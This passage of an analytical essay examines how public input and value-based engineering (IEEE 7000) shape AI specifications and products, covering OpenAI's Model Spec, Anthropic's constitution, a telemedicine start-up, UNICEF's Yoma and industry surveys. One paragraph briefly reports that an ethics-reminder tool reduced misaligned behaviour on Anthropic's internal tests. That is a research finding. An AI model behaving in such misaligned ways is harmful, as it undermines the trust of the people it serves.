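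The public model's answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. If so, the model was doing what the participants had asked for. People who want an impartial chatbot do not want it to favor their politics, so how closely a model's answers match public opinion is a poor test of whether it respects the public's values.

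The study did not directly test whether the model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet measured how closely such a model follows each principle. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. In value-based engineering, by contrast, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the values, and testers check each requirement.

### Interviews about hard questions

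Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the statements the public chose are vague. Hardly anyone would vote against "The AI should always do the right thing", but it gives a model no guidance. Some of the agreement in the first experiment may therefore come from vague wording.

They started instead with three difficult messages to a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one from someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used at the US Capitol. Each participant chose a message and discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4. If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about their own choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then summarised the answer in a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card for the abortion question is about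 whether the model can help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card.

GPT-4 next wrote stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation, such as advising someone in distress. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used for web pages. A value ranks higher if people consider it wiser than other values, especially if those values rank highly themselves.

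The resulting graph was nearly free of contradictions, with only one small cycle in which each value was judged wiser than the one before. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women experts. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent considered the graph fair even if their own value did not win.

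The votes are harder to interpret than these figures suggest, because the researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have approved of a change because the story was convincing, even if the new value was no better. Showing some of them a story in the opposite direction would test this. If many also approved of the reverse, the arrow would be weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

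Describing typical situations is a useful compromise between stating a universal rule and specifying the full context. A developer learns more from "advising someone in distress" than from "be helpful", but the description leaves out whether the person is in a clinic with a counsellor next door or alone at night. The paper's three questions also cover only a tiny part of what people ask, and it leaves training a model on the graph to future work.

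### Ranking answers to revise the Model Spec

OpenAI's participants each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

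The 80 per cent agreement may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the text. Such a model might often agree with people without reading the Model Spec. Running the same comparison without the document would show how much of the agreement depends on it.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, they used a language model to suggest changes and test whether these brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The automated method can handle far more answers, but only the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not show the final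 proposals to the participants, so they could not say whether the new wording expressed what they meant.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, one adopted change clarifies that the model may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of politician, party or campaign. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It postponed erotica for adults, which a large share of participants supported, until it had better safeguards. For the September 2025 update, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list improvements based on the public input.

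OpenAI's refusal over political content is defensible. A participant who ranks answers to a single prompt sees what the person asking would get, but not the voters who would receive thousands of tailored messages. Those voters are indirect stakeholders, and the exercise was poorly suited to finding out what they would want. But OpenAI alone decided which of the public's wishes were too risky, and the participants had no chance to reply.

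### The 2026 successor and Anthropic's dialogues

A ranking shows which answer people prefer but not why. CoVal's participants therefore also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues published this dataset and a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for most prompts.

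The criteria come closer to testable requirements than anything in the earlier projects. When a parent asks for help explaining to a child the family's beliefs about being gay, one criterion is that the answer include at least three ways to start the conversation. Another requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and a third requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would see a conflict between the last two, even though the short version is supposed to contain only compatible criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

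In a check with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the participants' average ranking more often, for about three in four pairs. All the answers to a prompt were versions of the same original, so people may have seen little difference between them. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare OpenAI's models, and stress that the criteria represent the participants' views and not the company's.

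Anthropic has held conversations with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says these conversations "might inform" the constitution, and that Anthropic will next talk with legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. In one conversation, scholars of character described how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic tested giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder or the pause to use the tool made the difference.

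Here a conversation clearly led to a system feature, but Anthropic chose both the guests and which idea to try. A Lawfare article raises the question of whether outside reviewers of the constitution will get any real authority to amend it.

### What a larger sample gains and what it loses

A broad sample of people, which no clinic could provide, suits a default that will affect people everywhere, and it can also show how much they disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 language models. It warns that people cannot express this variety if they have to choose between very similar answers. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by generating three of its four answers from different points of view.

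Even a large sample can miss the people who matter most in a particular setting. If an illness affects one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,002 people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody who has it. A clinic for that illness would find such people among its patients. Surveying more users does not fully solve this problem. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI (*2026 Public Benefit Report*, 2026), but the survey did not include people who are affected by the model without using it.

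Requirements are also less definite without a specific context of use. Under one principle in the public constitution, the model should choose the answer that is "most easily understandable". This principle can improve training, but testers cannot use it to pass or fail a model, because it only compares answers and sets no minimum. The clinic knows who its patients are, so it can require that nine out of ten of them explain a consent text correctly.

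Almost no organisational requirements remain. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. That was correct for their purpose, but in a value register the statement could have led management to ask, for example, who should read reports of suspected abuse and what they should do next.

A public survey is therefore a reasonable way to choose defaults, as long as somebody rechecks them in each context of use. As with any method based on agreement, the values people agree on may still be wrong.

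### Dividing the requirements between developer and deployer

A practical way to divide the work between a model's developer and its deployer is to give each duty to whoever can change the cause of the failure. (OpenAI's documents call deployers "developers", and Anthropic's call them "operators".) For the clinic's chat service, the division could look like this:

| Requirement | Model developer | Clinic |
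|---|---|---|
| Patients with signs of an emergency are told to get help at once | Trains and tests the model on such cases and publishes the results for each language | Adds the local emergency number and tests the service with its own patients' wording |
| Patients control whether anyone stores their chats | Discloses what it stores itself and lets the clinic switch this off | Designs the consent screen and tries it on patients |
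| Updates do not make the advice worse | Announces updates and keeps the old version available for a while | Repeats its tests before switching |

The clinic cannot use this table to shift responsibility for a patient's injury to the developer. Spiekermann and Winkler hold the operator of a service responsible for its whole network of suppliers, so the table only sets out what the clinic and the developer owe each other. The clinic should include the items in the middle column in its contract with the developer, because it has no other way to enforce them. If the developer refuses, the clinic has to choose another model or record the gap as a residual risk.

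A published specification helps the clinic see which of its requirements the model is already meant to meet, but it is not evidence that the model meets them. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and that the document covers the model, not the whole product. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for its general-access models, and the online edition mentions specialised models that do not fully fit it. A clinic that buys a specialised model should ask which parts of the specification still apply to it.

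Both companies let deployers adjust the defaults. OpenAI ranks instructions in the order root, system, developer, user and guideline, where root contains its own unchangeable rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a similar order at Anthropic, with the company first, then operators, then users. Ranking deployers above users makes sense when the deployer knows the setting best, but it gives a deployer with bad motives power over users, and third parties have no place in the order. The developer's hard rules have to protect them, much as human rights agreements set an outer limit for a single product.

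Such rules work only if the model receives the relevant facts. Suppose the housing association asks a model to score applicants for "fit with our community", using answers about their holidays and diet. The request may not show that the score will keep out a religious minority. The developer therefore also needs terms of use, monitoring and a way for rejected applicants to complain, and the association still has to examine its own ranking.

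When a company offers its model directly to the public, it is both developer and deployer, so it cannot leave the deployer's share of the work to anyone else. It also knows more about the context of use than it did during training. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025 and clarified its guidance on their relationships with the chatbot in August 2026. For a group this specific, the company can return to the ordinary method of interviewing teenagers, parents and teachers, agreeing on thresholds with them, and checking after launch whether the chatbot meets those thresholds.

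## What happened when companies tried it

The telemedicine start-up tried such interviews, thresholds and checks on its own product, working with researchers in Vienna from mid-2018 to early 2019. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) describes the result. Spiekermann was helping to write IEEE 7000 at the time, so one of the people evaluating the method was also developing it.

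### From 12 values to 14 clusters

When the work began, the start-up had a business plan and a prototype website but no patients. It planned to build its database by regularly asking ordinary doctors to recommend only colleagues they would choose for their own treatment. An advisory board would review the names. Patients would fill in a form before each video call, and the company hoped to later train an AI diagnosis tool on these forms.

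Spiekermann and colleagues made assumptions about the future so that everyone would analyse the same service. Recommended specialists would get 30 to 40 per cent of their business from referrals. More than a tenth of patients would speak too little German to hold a conversation. Patients would call from a desktop computer at home, because the researchers thought people should not discuss their health in places like a bus stop. The last assumption excludes people without a computer, even if they own a phone, and the team later listed this exclusion among the threats to equality.

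The 18 student teams from the roadmap experiment played the stakeholders, and nobody consulted real ones. The researchers acknowledge that the start-up would need to do so for a real design. The 2019 account lists nine stakeholder groups that the students considered, and the 2020 paper by Spiekermann and Winkler lists 20, probably because it divides patients and doctors more finely.

The accounts also give different totals for values, because they count different things:

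| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 12 | Values in the start-up's business plan |
| 467 | Effects that the teams described, 214 of them bad and 253 good |
| 54 and 63 | Different values that the service could harm and promote |
| 93 | Different values after the analysts had unified names and removed duplicates |
| 14 | Clusters, each built around one core value |

The 54 and 63 come from Spiekermann and Winkler's 2022 article. They are compatible with the larger numbers if each value came up about four times on average. Together they make 117, 24 more than 93, so 24 values would have to be on both lists. Privacy is an obvious candidate, because it is harmed if the company sells diagnoses but protected if a shy patient can ask a delicate question from home. This explanation is plausible but not certain, since the two accounts may rely on different rounds of coding.

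The increase from 12 values to 93 is less impressive than it looks, because eighteen teams searched for values, while the business plan only had to present a business. The 93 also count "self-care" and "self-caring" separately and include greed and envy, which are harms. It is more telling that trust and equality both became core values, though the researchers' summary of the plan mentions neither. Trust came up more often than anything except health. The students worried, for example, that patients would rarely see the same doctor twice and that a doctor who never met them in person might misdiagnose them.

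### Knowledge or equality

The researchers advised the chief executive to put doctors' knowledge first. General practitioners and specialists would use the platform to help one another with difficult diagnoses, and would keep learning as they did so. The database of good specialists would grow out of their cooperation, patients in rural areas would get better care, and doctors would have a reason to support the service. But the company would have to store and share a lot of patient data, so it would need a very secure system.

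The chief executive chose equality as the top value, followed by trustworthiness and accuracy. This turned the service into something like a help desk that refers patients quickly and stores as little about them as possible. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, this also lowers the cost of protecting privacy.

It is hard to say who was right. The researchers had a good argument about doctors' support, but uninsured patients might well have preferred the chief executive's order, and nobody asked them. The five requirements derived from equality, all organisational, also depended on people outside the company, because the start-up could not make specialists treat poor patients at a lower price.

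Doctors were the main obstacle. The chief executive heard about the core values and the ethical problems a year into the project, and he did not want to hear that competition and distrust among doctors could undermine his idea of ranking specialists. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations and gave up the idea after they declined to cooperate.

This is the case's best evidence that an ethical analysis can help a company, because the students had seen that the service needed lasting support from the medical profession. If the chief executive had acted on their warning, he might have saved a year. But Spiekermann and Winkler tell the story in hindsight and do not say why the associations declined. A few conversations with experienced doctors might have produced the same warning. The alternative the researchers recommended also remained untested, and would have relied even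 more on doctors' cooperation.

Spiekermann and Winkler report no outcome for patients. If the service had opened, the company could have tested its commitment to equality by counting how many uninsured patients got an appointment with the specialist it recommended.

### Finding harms and investing anyway

Many of the student teams shared the chief executive's optimism. Bednar asked them whether they would invest in the service after they drew up a roadmap, and again after each ethical analysis. Sixteen of the 18 teams found harms in all three analyses, but at the end 15 teams said they would invest in a version that included their own improvements. Six teams answered yes to all eight questions about investing, and two answered no every time.

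In their written reasons, some teams weighed harms against benefits, others mentioned only the benefits, and the rest ignored the ethical analysis and wrote about the technology's great future. When it considered people's character, one team listed 8 benefits and 11 harms, including damage to patients' trust and doctors' honesty. It still wanted to invest, arguing that the service should offer privacy and quality. Another team saw a "big opportunity" in being first to market.

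The students who analysed the other two products changed their minds more often. About 90 per cent would have invested in the courier app or the teddy bear after the roadmap, but only 50 to 60 per cent at the end. Bednar also ran a follow-up study in which 31 people assessed the courier app, each using one of the three ethical theories:

| Would invest | Courier app, follow-up (31 people) | Telemedicine (18 teams) |
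|---|---|---|
| Before any ethical analysis | 21 (68%) | 13 (72%) |
| Afterwards, in the original design | 10 (32%) | 11 to 13 (61–72%), depending on the analysis |
| Afterwards, with their own improvements | 28 (90%) | 15 (83%) |

(Bednar's text gives 27 people for the last figure in the follow-up, but her results for the three groups add up to 28.)

The finding that people ignore their own criticism therefore applies mainly to the telemedicine service. Bednar suspects that the chief executive's live presentation won the teams over. This is plausible, but unlike the follow-up group, the telemedicine teams also worked together, used all three theories and assessed a service that promised better health. A researcher could isolate the effect of the presentation by showing it to half the teams and giving the others the same plan in writing.

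Investing despite a long list of harms is not always a mistake, because ten minor annoyances may matter less than one patient who gets treatment in time. Some teams may also have considered the harms fixable without saying so. At least six teams at some point rejected the service even though they had listed more benefits than harms, in some cases because they doubted that it would make money.

The last row of the table is more worrying for a company. Nearly everyone in the follow-up accepted the courier app once they imagined it with their own improvements, but those improvements existed only on paper. If a team finds a harm, writes down a remedy and approves the product on the same afternoon, the analysis may make the team more confident without making anyone safer. Someone other than the person who proposed the remedy should therefore judge whether it works, and the company should reconsider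 its approval after trying the remedy on a prototype.

### UNICEF's youth platform

Yoma is a platform for young people in Africa that UNICEF helped build. Jordanova-Duda (2022) reports in *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* that the project began as a way to spot talent with AI and, after value-based engineering, became a community platform where young people support one another.

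Yoma's chief technology officer, Lohan Spies, told Spiekermann in an interview that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would definitely use it again. He particularly liked that it served stakeholders instead of following what he called a "founder-mentality".

Spies's figure of 80 per cent is an impression, and it is unclear what it refers to. He was talking about how people design a system, so he may not have meant that 80 per cent of the software changed. He was answering one of the method's developers, which may have made him more generous. His willingness to use the method again is better evidence, because he knew how much work it had been.

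The new purpose is also more informative than the percentage, but the new product is not necessarily better. A talent search might have found jobs for a few gifted people, while a community may help many people a little. Comparing the two would require knowing how many users went on to training or work and whether they felt supported, but neither account of the case includes these results.

### An education provider's office software

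The third case comes from msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy. Its client offers coaching, training and apprenticeships and is, according to msg Plaut, Austria's largest private education provider. The two companies were developing administrative software (an enterprise resource planning, or ERP, system) that includes an AI assistant. Svenja Schröder, msg Plaut's head of requirements engineering, explains in IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* that they expected ethical and operational concerns and applied the standard in a series of workshops.

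Unlike the telemedicine case, this one involved people with a real stake in the system. Schröder says the project built trust with the client's works council, which represents employees, and addressed the council's concerns. Office software of this kind could easily be used to monitor staff, so the council was an obvious stakeholder. The client said the workshops let people speak openly about their worries and wishes.

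Schröder names no requirement that came out of the workshops, so readers cannot tell what the developers did differently because of them. She says the process secured users' acceptance early, but gives no survey or usage figures. The system was still in development, which would explain the lack of results. Her company sells this kind of work, and the interview appeared on the website of the organisation that publishes the standard.

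| Case | Who reported on it | Main change reported | Results for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine | Developers of the method | A new top value; the company later dropped the ranking of specialists | None |
| Yoma | Its technology chief, interviewed by a developer of the method; a journalist | Talent spotting became a community platform | None |
| Education provider | The consultancy that ran the workshops | Open discussion of concerns, including with the works council | None |

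The encyclopedia article *Value-based engineering* mentions other uses of the method, in Vienna's online platform for its residents and in a study of the ethics of cultured meat and seafood. It also notes that not all uses are known. Organisations are more likely to announce a success than to admit they gave up halfway, so the known cases probably make the method look better than a complete list would.

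The last column may be empty partly because of how the developers view measurement. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that the same system can seem private or transparent to one user but not to another, so numbers alone cannot prove that it is ethical. They recommend collecting users' stories and experiences. They also treat the value register as objective proof of the engineers' good intentions, and suggest measuring an organisation's "ethical maturity" by how many core values it addresses.

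Patients care about what happens to them, and a well-meaning team can build a service that turns them away. A measure can be useful without capturing all of a value. The method already calls for thresholds, and a company that sets one before launch can later check whether the service met it and publish the result.

### How companies usually handle ethical requirements

Most teams that build AI do not follow IEEE 7000, so it is also worth knowing what they do without it. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, surveyed 29 people with experience of building AI. Respondents ticked every type of requirement that they worked with:

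| Type of requirement | Respondents (of 29) |
|---|---|
| What the AI should do | 21 |
| What the rest of the software should do | 16 |
| Data | 15 |
| Non-functional, for the AI | 7 |
| User experience and interface, for the AI | 7 |
| Ethical | 6 |
| None at all | 3 |

In the survey, 72 per cent of respondents specified functions for the AI and 21 per cent specified ethical requirements. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that practitioners may consider ethics unimportant or too general to specify, lack time and money, or not understand what ethical requirements are. The survey did not test these explanations, which call for different remedies, such as an example for a team that does not know how to write an ethical requirement, or funding from a manager for a team without a budget.

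The survey is too small to show how common the practice was. Even if the sample had been random, 6 out of 29 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 10 and 38 per cent. The researchers instead recruited through their own contacts and social media. Sixteen respondents described themselves as researchers, though most of these also had other roles, and only three had worked in requirements engineering.

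The labels may also leave some ethical work uncounted. Ten respondents chose reducing bias in the data as something requirements work should cover or already covered, and 19 chose explaining to users how the system uses their information. Someone who writes a rule about biased data may file it under "data" and leave "ethical" unticked. The results also describe practice before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so they should not be read as a description of what companies do today.

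For *Implementing AI Ethics* (2023), Agbese, Khan, Mohanani and a fourth colleague interviewed ten managers, both executives and consultants, from ten Finnish software companies for 30 to 60 minutes each. Most of the managers had no clear idea of what an ethical requirement was. Some thought of general business ethics and others of technical qualities such as reliability. In practice, they handled ethics mainly as a legal duty, above all under the GDPR, which one manager described as almost an everyday matter.

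Several companies saw no financial value in going further. One explained that if customers do not demand ethical features, they will not pay for them, and the company will not build them. This makes business sense, but it ignores people who are not customers. For example, when a landlord buys tenant-screening software, the landlord is the customer, so a family that the software wrongly rejects cannot influence the company by refusing to buy it.

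The study interviewed ten people, some of whom were recommended by other participants, so it cannot show how common these views are, but it suggests how ethical requirements reach managers who are not looking for them. Privacy was already part of the companies' routine because a law with large fines required it. Several managers thought companies could raise other ethical concerns through their existing business risk procedures, since executives already read those reports. This would take little extra work, but business risk reports cover what could hurt the company, so they may leave out harm to people who will never complain.

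One manager suggested marketing ethical AI the way energy companies market green electricity. This could help with qualities that customers can see or that an outsider certifies. It would do less for the telemedicine service's young doctors, because customers wouldn't notice that those doctors were losing patients.

### Ethical debt

Teams that postpone such problems may find them harder to solve later. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that create more work in future. *The Ethical Requirements Stack* (Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson, 2026) applies the idea to ethics. It defines ethical debt as a gap between an organisation's principles and what its software does, which grows when teams put ethical questions off, answer them only in part or handle them inconsistently.

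The telemedicine start-up is an example of ethical debt. It could have dealt with doctors' distrust easily while the service was still an idea. Two years later, the chief executive had to abandon the feature that was supposed to set the company apart. Ethical debt often harms people outside the company, whereas technical debt usually harms the company that wrote the poor code. If the start-up's ranking had succeeded, the doctors left out of it would have borne the loss, and the company might never have noticed the debt.

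The 2026 paper also criticises IEEE 7000 because its sequential phases can fit badly with agile development, in which teams build software in short rounds and keep changing the plan. Spiekermann, however, told Jordanova-Duda that the standard suits modern software development because it includes monitoring and repeated adjustment, and she compared an unintended harm to a value with a software bug. Both descriptions can be true, since a team can fix a confusing consent screen in the next round but cannot replace its business purpose every two weeks.

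As an alternative, the paper proposes breaking each ethical theme down into objectives, features and small tasks that fit into an agile team's usual list of work. For privacy, the theme might be compliance with data protection law, and one task might be to let users view, change or delete their data at any time. Ten researchers tried this for a fictional fitness app in two workshops of about three hours each, using seven cards from the ECCOLA deck. They wrote 249 requirements, and ChatGPT added 620.

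This was a demonstration, not a trial in a company, as the authors acknowledge. It did not measure whether the method reduces ethical debt, and 869 requirements for one fitness app could even increase it. A team that can build 30 of them in the next few months has to postpone the rest. Language models have made requirements much easier to write, but someone still has to read them all to find out which ones matter.

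### What adoption costs

None of the three cases gives a cost in money or total working hours. In the telemedicine case, the experts took several days to sort the 467 effects into clusters, and a company would also have to pay for recruiting stakeholders, writing the register and updating it after launch. Jordanova-Duda reports that Spiekermann thinks ethical development takes a little more effort, especially in the early phase. Spiekermann also expects it to pay off through more attractive products, more motivated staff and lower legal costs. She may be right, but these are predictions without figures.

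Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a company with a running system must be prepared to invest heavily, because the analysis typically leads to a very different idea of the product and often a different architecture. They also concluded from the telemedicine case that managers are less willing to change course when the business purpose is already fixed. In their 2020 paper, they advise companies to use the method either early, while they are still open to a new purpose, or when they are in such serious ethical trouble that they will accept radical change.

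Starting early has a disadvantage too. The telemedicine teams had no users to observe, so they had to guess how patients and doctors would behave. A company could reduce this problem by spending a day with a few doctors and patients before it writes the business plan, then doing the full analysis when it has a prototype to show them. The chief executive would then have heard about the doctors' distrust before he spent a year on the idea.

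Dealing with suppliers is another large cost. Citing earlier research, Spiekermann and Winkler report that companies write less than 30 per cent of their software themselves and assemble the rest from existing parts. The telemedicine start-up expected to have a lot of control over the medical records it stored with its cloud provider, but little over the video calls, because video companies offered only standard contracts. Patients would have described their symptoms on those calls, so the start-up looked for video software it could buy and run itself. In general, a company may have to give up a preferred supplier or build a component itself, which a small firm may not be able to afford.

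The method also requires people to work differently. Spiekermann and Winkler cite research in which 40 per cent of engineers did not feel responsible for the privacy and security of their systems, and note that many leave ethical questions to the legal department. The Finnish managers similarly treated ethics as a matter of data protection law. A company that wants its engineers to write ethical requirements therefore has to make this part of their job and give them time to do it. It also needs managers who will act on the organisational requirements, because the engineers have no power to carry these out themselves.

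Finally, a company may have to give up income. The start-up's business plan mentioned patients' diagnosis data as a possible long-term source of profit. If the start-up promises never to sell these data, it has to either charge patients more or find investors who will accept lower returns. Higher fees would make the service harder to afford for the poor and uninsured patients whom the chief executive most wanted to help.
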